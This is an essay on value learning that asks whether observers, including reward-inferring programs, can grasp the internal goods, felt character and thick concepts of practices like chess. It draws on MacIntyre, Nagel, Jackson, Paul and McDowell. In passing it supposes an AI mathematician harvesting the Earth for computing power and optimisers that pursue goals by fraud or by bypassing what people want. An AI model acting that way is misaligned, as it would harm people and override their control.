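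MacIntyre defines a practice as a "coherent and complex form of socially established co-operative human activity" with its own standards of excellence, which partly define the activity. By trying to meet those standards, people obtain goods internal to the practice. Over time they become capable of greater excellence and develop their ideas of what the activity is for. Sinnicks (2014), in *Practices, Governance, and Politics*, lists MacIntyre's examples, including chess, physics, farming and portrait painting. Bricklaying and planting turnips do not count, because MacIntyre thinks a practice is more than a set of technical skills.

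MacIntyre imagines a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants sweets. An adult gives her sweets for playing once a week, and more if she wins. As long as she plays only for the sweets, she has no reason not to cheat if she can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that she will eventually come to play for the goods of chess itself, which he describes as "a certain highly particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity". If she cheats then, she deprives herself of what she is playing for, because winning by cheating involves none of these goods.

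Sweets, money and prestige are external goods, which a child learning chess could get in many other ways, unlike the internal goods of the game. Adults can also take up a practice for its external goods and then discover its internal ones. Sinnicks cites MacIntyre's example of fishermen who join a crew for the wages and learn from the rest of the crew to care about fishing well.

This is a problem for methods that infer a fixed reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues modelled learners who gradually discover preferences they had from the start, whereas MacIntyre's child acquires a new preference that no record of her behaviour before she learned chess could have revealed. If the players' idea of good chess is also developing, the observer's estimates may have no final answer to approach.

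The child's change of motive should still show in her behaviour, since she would go on playing after the sweets stopped. Motives should also show in Sinnicks's example of a world in which every grandmaster plays only for money and prestige. Chess would still be a practice in that world, but none of its best players would really be engaged in it. They would have no reason not to cheat, and no reason to stay if they could earn more elsewhere. Even if an observer could not tell their motives from their moves, he might learn a great deal about them from what they did when another game offered bigger prizes.

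### How closed is a practice?

Sinnicks describes practices as "cognitively closed", meaning that inexperienced people do not know enough about a practice to judge it or how well the experienced people are doing. The goods of a practice, he writes, "can be fully known only by those who have experience of them". Kazakov (2021), in *Exclusion and Legitimacy*, says similarly that people can adequately recognise internal goods only by taking part. He gives the example of a dozen electric guitars that are built to the same famous design and look nearly identical. Their prices might range from a hundred dollars to ten thousand, and their quality differs just as widely.

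The words "fully" and "adequately" are important, because there are three different claims that someone might make about outsiders:

- They misdescribe what participants are doing.
- They cannot judge how well participants do it.
- They cannot know anything about what makes it worth doing.

Outsiders can misdescribe a chess game, but an observer could learn the rules from a book in an afternoon and would then be able to tell a resignation from an interruption. Hart, Winch and Geertz give reasons to learn how the players see the game, which an observer might do without ever playing.

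Judging excellence is harder, because results do not show which games were good. The observer can rank the members without knowing how a knight moves, since chess ratings depend only on results. But the woman with the endgame books may play beautifully for forty moves and then lose through one careless mistake. To notice this, the observer has to apply the players' standards. Philosophers such as John McDowell and Bernard Williams have disagreed about whether someone who does not share a group's standards can learn to apply its evaluative concepts.

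Sinnicks treats the ability to judge as a matter of degree, with beginners less qualified than people who excel. That makes the boundary between insiders and outsiders less clear. A chess player who loses most of her games may be a poor judge of a grandmaster's play, and a lifelong spectator may judge it better than someone who learned the rules last week.

Outsiders can know something of a practice's goods, and Sinnicks and Kazakov do not claim otherwise. A non-player can learn something from MacIntyre's phrase about analytical skill and competitive intensity. Kazakov notes that people describe such goods by comparison, saying for example that a general is "playing chess" with the enemy, and that without a comparison they resort to clumsy phrases like "a highly particular kind of". The observer at the club may also be able to infer from the member's choices that she gets something from the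 games themselves, and to estimate how much she would give up for it, while having only a vague idea of what it is.

Closure also makes it hard to say which activities lack internal goods. Most philosophers have little experience of planting turnips, so by MacIntyre's own standard they may be poor judges of whether it is a practice. Sinnicks accepts this, saying that MacIntyre may be wrong about particular cases and that scholars would have to reconsider turnip planting if it found serious advocates.

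Sinnicks concludes that no general set of rules for management can ensure that work has internal goods, because only people who know a particular practice can tell which compromises would spoil it. Outsiders can still help by regulating against things that threaten practices in general. An outsider could forbid members of the chess club to sell games, for example, without being able to judge whether shorter time limits would ruin the club's chess.

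### Promoting chess by playing it

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Peli Grietzer uses MacIntyre's idea of a practice to argue that much of what people value does not take the form of a goal. Grietzer describes these values with the formula "promote x x-ingly". For example, art is the artistic promotion of art, and someone who cares about honesty promotes it honestly.

The main example is mathematics, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it. Good mathematics can mean an elegant proof, a clear explanation or a strong theorem, and Tao observes that work good in one of these ways tends to lead to work good in others. Grietzer concludes that excellent mathematics is excellent partly because it leads to more of it. Of the mathematical work a mathematician could do, whatever most helps mathematics is usually the most excellent, so there is normally little point in asking whether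 she does good work for its own sake or for what it will lead to. Grietzer admits that the work that most helps mathematics is not always the most excellent, for instance if a billionaire promised research mathematics $100 billion on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand.

Chess is similar, because a well-played game teaches both players and makes them better opponents. Suppose a program infers that the woman with the endgame books wants to bring about as much good chess as possible. It could achieve this by having computers play each other all night in the empty hall, or by sending her the best moves through an earpiece, but neither would give her what she comes for.

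Grietzer gives two reasons why such values fit badly with maximising a quantity, one of which concerns the means people use. Scientists mostly promote what they believe to be true by publishing research that others can check. If they only wanted to maximise belief in the truth, they would also use propaganda, bribery and fraud whenever these worked. Since any scientist may be wrong, science does better when all scientists restrict themselves to scientific methods and let the community sort good ideas from bad.

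The other reason is that the quantity of excellence means little outside the practice. If Aristotle's work is among the greatest in philosophy, and someone wants as much philosophical excellence as possible, should they fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece? Should each extra copy count for less? Grietzer thinks these questions have only arbitrary answers. A philosopher trying to do good work never has to answer them, because she only needs to compare the directions philosophy could take next.

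In the notes to the essay, Grietzer accepts that any policy can be rewritten as a utility function, so one could describe a mathematician. Grietzer's objection is that the function would look unnatural and would rely on concepts that already combine actions with their results.

Grietzer even outlines such a function, for virtues like kindness that apply to every activity. Each action $a$ gets a score, $x(a)$, for how kind it is, or how honest, or whatever $x$ may be. The value of the action is then

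$$U(a)=f\big(x(a)\big)+g\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid a]\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[X\mid a]$ is the total score the person can expect from her later actions if she does $a$ now. Both $f$ and $g$ have upper limits, and the limit on $g$ is lower.

Suppose the limits for chess are 10 and 4. A serious game that the member plays as well as she can might be worth 9 + 2 = 11 to her. Coaching two beginners who could become good opponents might be worth 8 + 3.5 = 11.5, so she coaches instead of playing. Then a donor offers to keep the club open for twenty years if she deliberately loses to him. That would be worth 1 + 4 = 5, so she refuses. Doubling the donation would make no difference, because $g$ has already reached its limit. If $g$ had no limit, she would throw the game for a large enough donation.

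Grietzer had proposed the same formula in an earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, where one commenter called the idea meaningless or tautological and warned that it would lead to circular arguments. Grietzer replied that it should work only for properties that promote themselves, meaning that acting in an $x$ way now reliably leads to more $x$ later. This answers the charge of tautology, because whether a property promotes itself is a matter of fact. But the formula still needs a score for every action, so someone has to know, for example, that throwing a game is terrible chess and that coaching is nearly as good as playing.

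If the observer had those scores, inferring how much the member cares about present and future chess would be a fairly ordinary problem. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues needed similar help, because their program could estimate how much weight agents gave each value only after it had learned what the value meant. Grietzer's argument is therefore more convincing against reward functions that count results, such as games won or played, than against reward functions in general. A function that describes the member well would have to include the players' own standards.

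It would also have to specify where the practice ends. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, and whether an AI mathematician would be doing mathematics when it harvested the Earth for computing power. Grietzer thinks these questions are difficult but not nonsensical. The observer faces a milder version of this problem with the endgame books, since studying them might be part of chess for the player or only preparation for it.

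### What insiders can miss

People who take part in a practice can fail to see what it does. Suppose the observer finds from the attendance record that most women who join the chess club leave within a month. The members think of themselves as welcoming and have never counted how many women leave. The observer then knows, from behaviour alone, something important about the club that its members do not.

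Kazakov considers feminist and postcolonial objections of this kind to academic philosophy. He argues that MacIntyre's followers ought to side with the critics, and that MacIntyre's theory can accommodate their objections. One way is to distinguish a practice from the institutions that support it. As Sinnicks explains, institutions pursue money and status, which can corrupt the practice they are supposed to protect. A follower of MacIntyre could therefore blame the chess club while still defending chess itself.

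That is reasonable if the women leave because of something the committee does. It is less convincing if they leave because experienced players think mocking a weak move is part of taking chess seriously. In that case the fault is in the players' standards, and people who have spent years learning those standards may be the least likely to notice it.

Insiders also have an interest in the practice's reputation. After eleven years of mostly losing, the woman with the endgame books has a motive to believe her Thursdays were well spent. Sinnicks thinks people engaged in a practice should largely govern themselves, but he makes an exception for work dominated by the pursuit of money, such as banking before the 2008 financial crisis. Bankers might claim to care about good banking whether or not they did. Someone has to check that claim against other evidence, and an outsider with a record of what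 the bankers did may be better placed to do so.

Experienced people disagree among themselves, too. In the 1870s Wilhelm Steinitz, later the first official world chess champion, began to win by building small advantages instead of launching brilliant attacks, and some of his contemporaries thought this cowardly. An observer who believed that only strong players could judge chess would have had no way to decide between Steinitz and his critics. MacIntyre can reply that he expects such disputes, since great practitioners change the standards of their practice, and later players did learn from Steinitz. But this also means that most insiders can be wrong at any one time. Tao, whose account of mathematics Grietzer relies on, wants outsiders to join a field's members in debating what counts as good work there, because a consensus within the field can leave it unbalanced. Grietzer quotes this in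 a note.

In his 1972 paper *Insiders and Outsiders*, the sociologist Robert Merton examined whether people must belong to a group to understand it. Some people in the United States were then arguing that only Black scholars could properly understand Black history. Merton distinguished the claim that insiders have a monopoly on understanding their group from the milder claim that they have an advantage. He objected to the monopoly claim because everyone belongs to many groups at once. If only Black people can understand Black people, then only Black women can understand Black women, and the groups keep getting smaller. By that reasoning, only chess club members who love endgames and usually lose could understand the woman with the endgame books.

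Merton also drew on the sociologist Georg Simmel's idea that a stranger, who has fewer commitments to a group, can sometimes examine it with less prejudice. He thought that insiders and outsiders tend to notice different things and should learn from each other. His argument is persuasive against the claim that insiders have a monopoly on knowledge, but it doesn't refute the milder claim, which is closer to Sinnicks's remark about who can "fully" know a practice's goods.

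Critics and historians who do not practise what they write about are a more direct challenge to closure. A chess historian who never plays may still judge old games very well. MacIntyre's defenders could answer that such a historian has relevant experience from years of replaying games, reading players' notes and talking to players. The sociologist Harry Collins has studied people who become fluent in a field in much this way. The answer is plausible, but it greatly weakens closure, because playing becomes the usual way to learn the standards of chess rather than the only way. It would also mean that the observer at the club, who already has every game, is held back less by never having played than by never having heard anyone discuss a game.

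## The case that what an activity feels like is closed to observers

A chess historian who judges old games well but has never played in a tournament may not know what it is like to have a winning position and forty seconds left on the clock. That tension is part of the felt character of chess, meaning what it is like for a player to take part. So is being so absorbed in a position that you stop hearing the room. Other practices have a felt character too. Someone who kneels in a ritual may feel a reverence that a visitor making the same movements does not.

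Enjoyment is only one part of what an activity feels like. The novelist Zadie Smith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, writes that her child gives her "not much pleasure at all" but a mixture of terror, pain and delight. The philosopher L. A. Paul says in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) that people who knew how much joy and stress parenthood would probably bring them would still not know its character. The woman with the endgame books might rate her Thursdays seven out of ten, and a friend might give his choir evenings the same score, but chess and singing would still feel very different.

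Someone who says that what an activity feels like is closed to observers may mean only that the observer has not had the experience. They may also mean that the observer does not know some fact about the experience, or cannot tell how much it matters to the person who has it. Nobody disputes that the observer at the club, who has never played chess, lacks the experience. But people who have never had a migraine know that sufferers badly want to avoid one. It therefore takes a further argument to show that an observer who lacks an experience cannot tell how much it matters.

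### The bat's point of view

Thomas Nagel published the best-known argument in 1974 and reissued it fifty years later as *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 2024). He says an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. He assumes bats are conscious because they are mammals. But most bats perceive the world by sonar, detecting the echoes of their own shrieks, and no human sense works like that.

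Nagel argues that people who imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight, and spending the day hanging upside down in an attic, learn only what it would be like for them to behave as a bat behaves. Their imagination has to draw on their own experience, which they cannot turn into a bat's by adding things or taking them away. They can infer from a bat's body and behaviour that it feels some kind of pain, fear and hunger, but their idea of these feelings remains schematic.

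Nagel thinks more facts about bats would not tell us what it is like to be one, and he compares experience with lightning to explain why. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as a physical event, because there is more to lightning than how it looks to people. Scientists learn more about such things by relying less on the human way of perceiving them. But an experience is how things are from a particular point of view, so a description that leaves out that point of view gets further from the experience.

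Nagel concludes that some observers cannot grasp certain facts about experience. He does not conclude that experience is private, since he treats a point of view as a type that many individuals can share. One person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough.

How much an observer misses therefore depends on who the observer is. A person watching the chess club has probably run out of time in an exam and noticed a mistake a second too late, so they should have a fair idea of what a bad Thursday there feels like. An observer with very different experiences, or none, could no more know this than Nagel could know what it is like to be a bat.

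Even if the argument is right, such an observer may still be able to tell what matters to the creature. Nagel recalls that bats sometimes got lost inside his country house, which alarmed him, and he supposes that the bats were alarmed too. He made this guess with no idea what a bat's alarm was like.

### Fred's tomatoes and Mary's room

An observer can also learn from behaviour that someone has an experience without learning what it is like. Frank Jackson (1982), in *The Qualia Problem*, imagines a man called Fred who sees two colours where everyone else sees red. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups, and he makes the same groups again after someone shuffles the tomatoes while he is blindfolded. Tests show that his eyes separate two bands of wavelengths that other people's eyes do not. This is good evidence that Fred sees an extra colour. But nobody else knows what the colour looks like,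 and Jackson thinks they could not learn this from any further information about Fred's brain.

The observer at the chess club might similarly notice that the woman with the endgame books chooses some quiet positions and avoids others that look the same to the observer. Her moves would show that she can tell them apart, but not how they differ for her.

Jackson's other example is Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including the causes and effects of each brain state. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something. If so, the physical facts did not include everything there is to know about seeing red.

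In *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), Jackson explains that Mary lacked knowledge of other people's experiences. She could not have known facts about her own experience of red, because she had not had one. But the people she studied had been seeing red all along, and they knew something about that experience that she did not. Mary knew far more about her subjects than anyone could learn about chess players from a club's records, so if she was missing a fact about her subjects, the observer at the club is surely missing one about the players.

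Some people deny that Mary would learn anything. SelfAwarePatterns' *The problem with Mary's room* (2020), a blog post, points out that complete physical knowledge would include every effect of red light on her own nervous system, and that she might be able to simulate these effects. If the tomato surprised her, she had not known everything physical. Jackson had already replied that Mary's powers of imagination are beside the point. If the physical facts were all the facts, she would know what seeing red is like without having to imagine it, and he finds it hard to believe that she could have deduced this from what she knew. Both sides come close to assuming what they want to prove.

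### New abilities instead of new facts

The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow agreed that Mary gains something, but denied that it is knowledge of a fact. Lewis argued in *What Experience Teaches* (1988) that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. A device that recognises shapes by comparing them with stored templates might hold a full written description of a shape it has never scanned and still fail to recognise that shape, because it has no template for it. On this view, Mary lacked something like a template while she was in her room.

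If Lewis is right, the observer could know every fact about what a running clock does to a player and still be unable to imagine how it feels. The observer would lack only the experience and some abilities that come with it.

Jackson replies with another story about Mary, in which she hears a lecture on scepticism about other minds while still in her room. After she sees the tomato, she thinks she knows more about what other people experience. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from a single case. Her abilities stay the same while she worries, so they can't be what she is worrying about. Jackson thinks she can only be worrying about whether she has learned a fact about other people, though he admits that this is not a proof.

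A defender of Lewis could say that Mary is wondering whether the experience she can now imagine is the same as other people's, and that her knowledge of their brains already answers that question. Raymont (1999) defends Jackson in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*. Another objection to Lewis is that knowing how to do something is itself a way of knowing facts, so Mary would learn new facts by gaining new abilities. *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* (2015) suggests that Lewis can answer this objection. Schwarz says in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that nearly everyone who writes about Lewis's view takes it to exclude knowledge of facts altogether, which he thinks misreads what Lewis meant by "information".

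The disagreement persists partly because two plausible ideas conflict. *Knowing What It Is Like* explains that people seem to need to fall in love to know what it is like, yet knowing what it is like also seems to be knowing the answer to a question, and answers usually state facts. An observer who accepts Lewis's view still cannot imagine the member's evening, so the dispute is about how to describe what the observer lacks.

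### Differences that could never show

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. Thirst, for instance, is roughly the state that a lack of water causes and that makes people drink. On this view, if two players would respond identically to everything that could happen to them, and each player's inner states also affected one another in the same ways, the two could not differ in what they felt, so neither could be more deeply absorbed than the other.

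Jackson later changed his mind and moved close to this view. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argues that people's knowledge of what seeing red is like has purely physical causes, and that their opinions should not go beyond the best account of how they came to hold them. He concludes that whatever Mary learns must be physical. He now thinks that seeing red gives her information about the roles that states inside her play. People usually have to gather a lot of evidence to get information of this kind, as a visitor to Chicago would to find out whether the weather is typical for the time of year. Mary gets it at a glance, so it seems to her to be about something beyond the physical. Jackson adds that a person can know what an experience is like without having had it, because a false memory of it would be enough.

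Nagel objects that functionalism leaves out the feeling itself. He sees no contradiction in the idea of what philosophers call a zombie, a creature that fits every physical and functional description of a person but has no inner life. A functionalist can answer that describing a zombie does not show that one could exist. Nagel partly agrees, because he suspects that an experience and the matching brain state are two aspects of a single thing that nobody yet has a concept for. If that is right, an exact physical copy of the woman with the endgame books would feel what she feels.

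Functionalists claim only that a real difference in feeling could show up somewhere, not that it will show up in what an observer has recorded. At a games club, a bored member who comes out of duty might play the same moves as an absorbed one. The two would probably react differently to an interruption or the offer of an early lift home, but the club's records may not include either event.

### A map of feelings

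Another reply is that people reveal the structure of their experience when they judge how alike two experiences are. Even Jackson, while he still thought Mary was missing a fact, allowed that black-and-white lectures could teach her that yellow is nearly as different from blue as white is from black. The members of the chess club could similarly say whether the tension of a running clock is more like stage fright or the last lap of a race. With enough of these judgements, an observer could draw a map that places similar feelings close together.

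Nagel proposes an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences that even creatures unable to have them could understand. He thinks it might work best for structural features, and he sees little use in loose comparisons, such as saying that red is like the sound of a trumpet. He expects that this method could explain much more about sight to a person blind from birth than people can now, but that it would eventually reach a "blank wall". Studies of blind adults and of language models have since tested how much of the structure of an experience words can convey.

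Fred's tomatoes show why a map may not be enough to know what an experience feels like. His two reds are as different from each other, and from every other colour, as yellow is from blue, so his friends can place both on a map without having any idea what they look like. The map is more useful to observers who have had some of the experiences on it. Someone who knows stage fright and has run races can place the feeling of the running clock between the two and form a reasonable idea of it, but someone who has felt nothing like either would know only how far apart the experiences are on the map.

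### Putting a value on an unfamiliar experience

Paul asks whether people can judge the value of an experience they have not had. Suppose someone has one chance to become a vampire. Her friends who have become vampires say it is wonderful, but that she can't understand it without becoming one. Paul calls such an experience transformative because it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way and changes what she cares about. Paul thinks having a child or moving to a very different country can also be transformative.

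Paul's argument is about people who decide by thinking about what their lives would be like. They cannot know what a transformative experience is like until they have had it, so they cannot use that knowledge to judge its value beforehand. They also cannot rely on their present tastes, because the experience may change those.

Paul is writing about people who choose for themselves, but she compares their position to an observer's. In a passage from her book quoted in The Marginalian (2017), she says that people may be unable to know at one time what they can know about themselves at another, just as one person's experience can be inaccessible to someone else. An observer who has never played chess therefore cannot find out what it is worth by imagining playing it.

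But Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that the value of an experience differs from what it is like, and that a person can estimate its value without knowing what it is like. People who have never spent a year in solitary confinement can tell that it would be bad. Or suppose Mary hears of a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair. Thousands of visitors have gone in, and all of them say they greatly valued the experience. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too. If she reads that half the people who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, like it and half find it slightly nauseating, she should think she is equally likely to have either reaction. Dougherty and colleagues say people can also learn from how others behave and from partly similar experiences of their own.

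According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that someone who follows the crowd into the closet is not choosing on the basis of what it will be like, and that people need to assign the values themselves in decisions that shape their lives. That is a reasonable worry about how to choose one's own future, but it has little force against the observer at the club, who is trying to learn what playing is worth to someone who already plays. If a player turns down a £50 prize for an easy game to play a hard one, she has put a value on the hard game herself.

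The philosopher Sarah Moss has raised a problem, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that affects observers more directly. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only one in ten do among those who decline an epidural, an injection for the pain. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural cannot say that her chances are one in two. Likewise, an observer who learns that most players find tournaments thrilling cannot assume that a new member will, because she may belong to a group that dreads them. Observing her choices over several years would help correct the estimate.

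Those choices would still give a value only for the whole evening. A hard game may be worth £50 more to her than an easy one because it absorbs her, because it improves her play, or because she wants strong players to respect her. An observer who has never been absorbed in anything may not think of absorption as a possible reason. Partly similar experiences help, since an observer who has been lost in a crossword at least knows what to look for. But people can overrate their ability to imagine what others feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nomy Arpaly's example of families who do not believe a depressed relative's account of the illness. The families have enough evidence to tell how much the illness matters, but they trust their own imaginations instead.

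### Feelings in theories of value learning

Most value learning methods model what people choose and ignore what they feel. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that this is a mistake, partly because wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, and researchers can suppress one without affecting the other. He suggests that things people both want and like should count for more than things they only want, which may be closer to compulsions.

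Sotala defines human values as concepts that the brain formed from situations in which a person was rewarded, and that now carry a good or bad feeling of their own, which he calls affect. After enough good Thursdays, just thinking of the club might give the woman with the endgame books a warm feeling. He proposes that this feeling is, at least in part, how the brain records the reward it expects. The feeling also changes with circumstances. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but they want and like them when short of salt. A machine using this definition would first find out what rewards a person, then work out which concepts carry good or bad feelings for her, and use the result to rank possible futures.

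The proposal gives feelings a place in value learning, but it covers only part of what an activity feels like. Sotala defines affect as positive or negative, so chess and choir could have the same score and feel nothing alike. The definition also counts feelings that people reject. He describes how someone who fears snakes may come to dread zoos, and then any situation that might lead to an invitation to one. The dread would make avoiding invitations one of her values, even if she thought the dread was absurd. Scheffler's definition would exclude this value, because she would not see the dread as merited. Sotala calls his focus on liking a preliminary conjecture and says the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

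Contributors to an alignment forum have discussed whether two creatures could behave identically but differ inwardly in ways that matter to their values. One thought they could, since a creature that acted exactly as he does might not have the same experiences. Another replied that this sounded like the familiar problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, but added that experience might depend on how a creature produces its behaviour. He doubted that a giant table listing a response to every situation would have a person's experiences, even though it could act just like a person. Functionalists could agree, because the table would have none of the inner states that lead a person to act. Armstrong and Mindermann's woman of pure habit is much like such a table.

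Another contributor imagined someone with two desires, only one of which ever affects what she does. An observer could not learn of the other from her behaviour, though it might show in the structure of her brain. A sceptic asked why a desire should count as real if the person claims it but never acts on it. The answer was that people sometimes hide what they want, in both what they say and what they do. That is plausible, but a hidden desire would still affect what she did if she were sure nobody would find out. A desire that could never affect anything she did or said would be harder to defend, and a functionalist would ask what made it a desire at all.

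## Whether an outsider can learn to judge as participants do

An observer who will never know how a brilliant attack feels might still learn to call it elegant whenever the players would. Elegance is a thick concept, because a player who calls a combination (a forcing series of moves, often with a sacrifice) elegant both praises and describes it. Calling a move good describes it less, since a dull, safe move can be good too. Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" and seems to have adapted it from Ryle's and Geertz's thick descriptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*.

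Suppose members of the chess club can submit their combinations to a committee, which pays £5 for each one it judges elegant, and the accounts record every verdict. The observer then has years of examples without having heard the players speak, and can try to predict the committee's verdict on the next combination.

### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell's 1981 paper *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* gives a reason to doubt that this would work. McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists, who hold that value judgements mainly express attitudes. On their account, a player who calls a combination elegant notices some neutral feature of the moves and then responds to it with admiration. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* illustrates the account with the Kumi, a tribe that the philosopher Allan Gibbard made up. The Kumi glory in killing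 members of other groups in the face of danger, and they call such acts "gopa". A visitor who found the killings appalling could still learn exactly which acts are gopa.

McDowell argues that if every value word worked like this, an outsider could learn where to apply it "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". He doubts that outsiders can always do so. Elegance depends on the moves, so the same moves in the same position can't be elegant in one game and clumsy in another. But elegant combinations need not share a feature that someone could pick out without seeing what players admire in them.

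One elegant chess combination might give up the queen to force checkmate. Another might contain no sacrifice, only a quiet king move that leaves the opponent with no good move. Yet players may find a queen sacrifice vulgar if a simple check would have won sooner. They might say that elegant combinations achieve a lot with a little, but an outsider would then have to learn what players count as a little.

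Philosophers call this supposed lack of a common pattern shapelessness. Margaret Little's example is cruelty, which includes kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party, but not causing a patient pain with a spinal tap. Simon Kirchin adds that each new fact can change the verdict. Refusing a child chocolate may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing the chocolate may be kinder still if someone has just hurt her feelings.

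An observer who only wants to predict verdicts doesn't need to know what "elegant" means. People used the word "water" for centuries before chemists found that water is H₂O, and a program could likewise discover a neutral pattern that matches the players' verdicts. McDowell's argument therefore counts against this observer only if no such pattern exists, including any that nobody could find by thinking about the word. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) holds that McDowell was making a claim of this sort about evaluation in general, not only about thick concepts. She thinks it would explain why outsiders cannot mimic insiders' judgements.

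Researchers could test whether outsiders can mimic insiders, but philosophers have mostly relied on examples like Little's. McDowell claimed only that there may be no pattern. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. The strongest conclusion he has seen defended is that, for all we know, evaluative concepts are shapeless. McDowell's outsider is also unusually incurious. An observer who wonders what the players see in a quiet king move has already begun to do what McDowell thinks is necessary.

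### Understanding the players without joining them

Williams agreed with McDowell that nobody could learn a thick concept just as an odd way of sorting neutral facts. But in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he described a sympathetic observer, such as an anthropologist, who learns to anticipate how people use a concept without sharing their values. The observer imagines caring about what they care about and uses that to work out what they would say. Williams called this the ethnographic stance. Hart's observer similarly understands a group's attitude to its rules without accepting the rules.

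Sympathetic observers are common. An atheist can often tell what a congregation would call blasphemous, and someone who rejects the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" may know which dances its defenders would condemn. Williams thought that people who reflect on their traditional way of life may lose its thick concepts, and with them some of what they knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they might instead keep the concepts and drop the values. A lapsed believer who still knows what counts as a sin seems to have done this.

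However, Williams's observer has a human imagination. Someone who has never played chess may have admired a short proof or a neat piece of joinery, and can start from that experience. A machine that has never admired anything would have to start from something else.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka's 2009 analysis of the word "just", as the encyclopedia describes it, makes the machine's task look more manageable. On their view, calling a distribution just means that it is good and that certain features of how it shares things out make it good, but the word's meaning does not specify which features. An outsider can therefore know what justice is about and still be unable to apply the word, because she doesn't know which ways of sharing the insiders think good. Elegance in chess might similarly concern how the means relate to the result. The observer would then have a large but well-defined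 task, which is to find out which relations the players think good.

### Learning a word from a few dozen examples

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) argue that there must be a pattern for outsiders to find. They point out that moral judgements depend heavily on descriptive information. For example, when we hear that someone broke a promise, we think she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that she did it to save a life, then return to our first judgement when we learn that many more people died as a result.

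Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument, which Tsu (2012) examines in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, is about how people learn concepts. Nobody sees every elegant combination, but a junior member of the club begins to recognise new ones after seeing perhaps a few dozen. They think the best explanation is that the elegant combinations have something in common, and that she has grasped it.

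What elegant combinations have in common might be complicated. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping resemblances. Similarly, one elegant combination might resemble a second because both are short, and the second might resemble a third because both use every piece, although the first and third are alike in neither respect. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all three still share a feature, since each is short or uses every piece. This is a genuine shared feature because the learner can apply it to a fourth combination, which she couldn't do with "is one of these three".

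Tsu reports Jay Garfield's objection that people have limited minds, so they could learn such a pattern only if it were fairly short and clear. But if it were, someone would have stated it by now, and nobody has done that even for the word "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that people know many things they cannot put into words, but Tsu thinks they still have to explain how anyone learns a pattern that is both very complex and impossible to state.

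Machine learning has weakened this objection. Neural networks learn to recognise faces from a finite number of examples, although nobody can write down the rule they follow. This shows that a learner can pick up a pattern nobody can state, but not that elegance has such a pattern.

The junior member's own reactions to the examples matter more, since she may sort combinations partly by the surprise and pleasure they give her. McDowell thinks that even people who learn to continue a series of numbers depend on inclinations they acquired in training as well as on the numbers they have seen. If the elegant combinations belong together partly because of how players react to them, an observer without those reactions would need far more examples, or a separate model of how players react. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give a good reason to think that someone like the players could learn the word from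 a few dozen cases, but their argument doesn't show that every observer could.

### Horses, pain and elegance

Väyrynen allows that we may be unable to say what all cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty, but he denies that this has anything to do with values. Philosophers have also failed to define "horse" or "red" in other terms, and it is hard to say what all painful things have in common besides being painful. Biologists have a similar difficulty with bodily structures. The same structure can develop even after a researcher disables one of the genes normally involved, so a description of the genes may not pick out every instance of the structure.

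Children and programs both learn to recognise horses without a definition. If elegance is shapeless only in the way that horses are, the observer at the chess club could learn to recognise it from examples too.

Outsiders may also make mistakes for reasons that have little to do with values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* points out that how painful something is depends on both its intensity and duration, and that people combine the two differently in different contexts. The club's committee might similarly expect more from a combination in a postal game, where the player had days to find it, than from one in a five-minute game. An observer who ignored this would misjudge elegance, but could correct the mistake by learning how long the players had to think.

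McDowell could accept most of this, since he believes that people need training in a practice to use almost any word, including the words of arithmetic. But then the outsider's difficulty is not specific to values, which is Väyrynen's point. His argument removes one reason to expect the outsider to fail but gives no reason to expect success. His own example of pain illustrates this, since a creature that had never felt pain might find it much harder to learn which things are painful than which animals are horses.

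### Inferring values with the wrong concepts

An observer looking for what elegant combinations have in common has to decide which resemblances to consider. *Thick Evaluation* (Kirchin, 2017) suggests that even "similar" and "relevant" can be evaluative concepts. A program that infers a reward function has the same problem, because it can weight only the features its designer listed.

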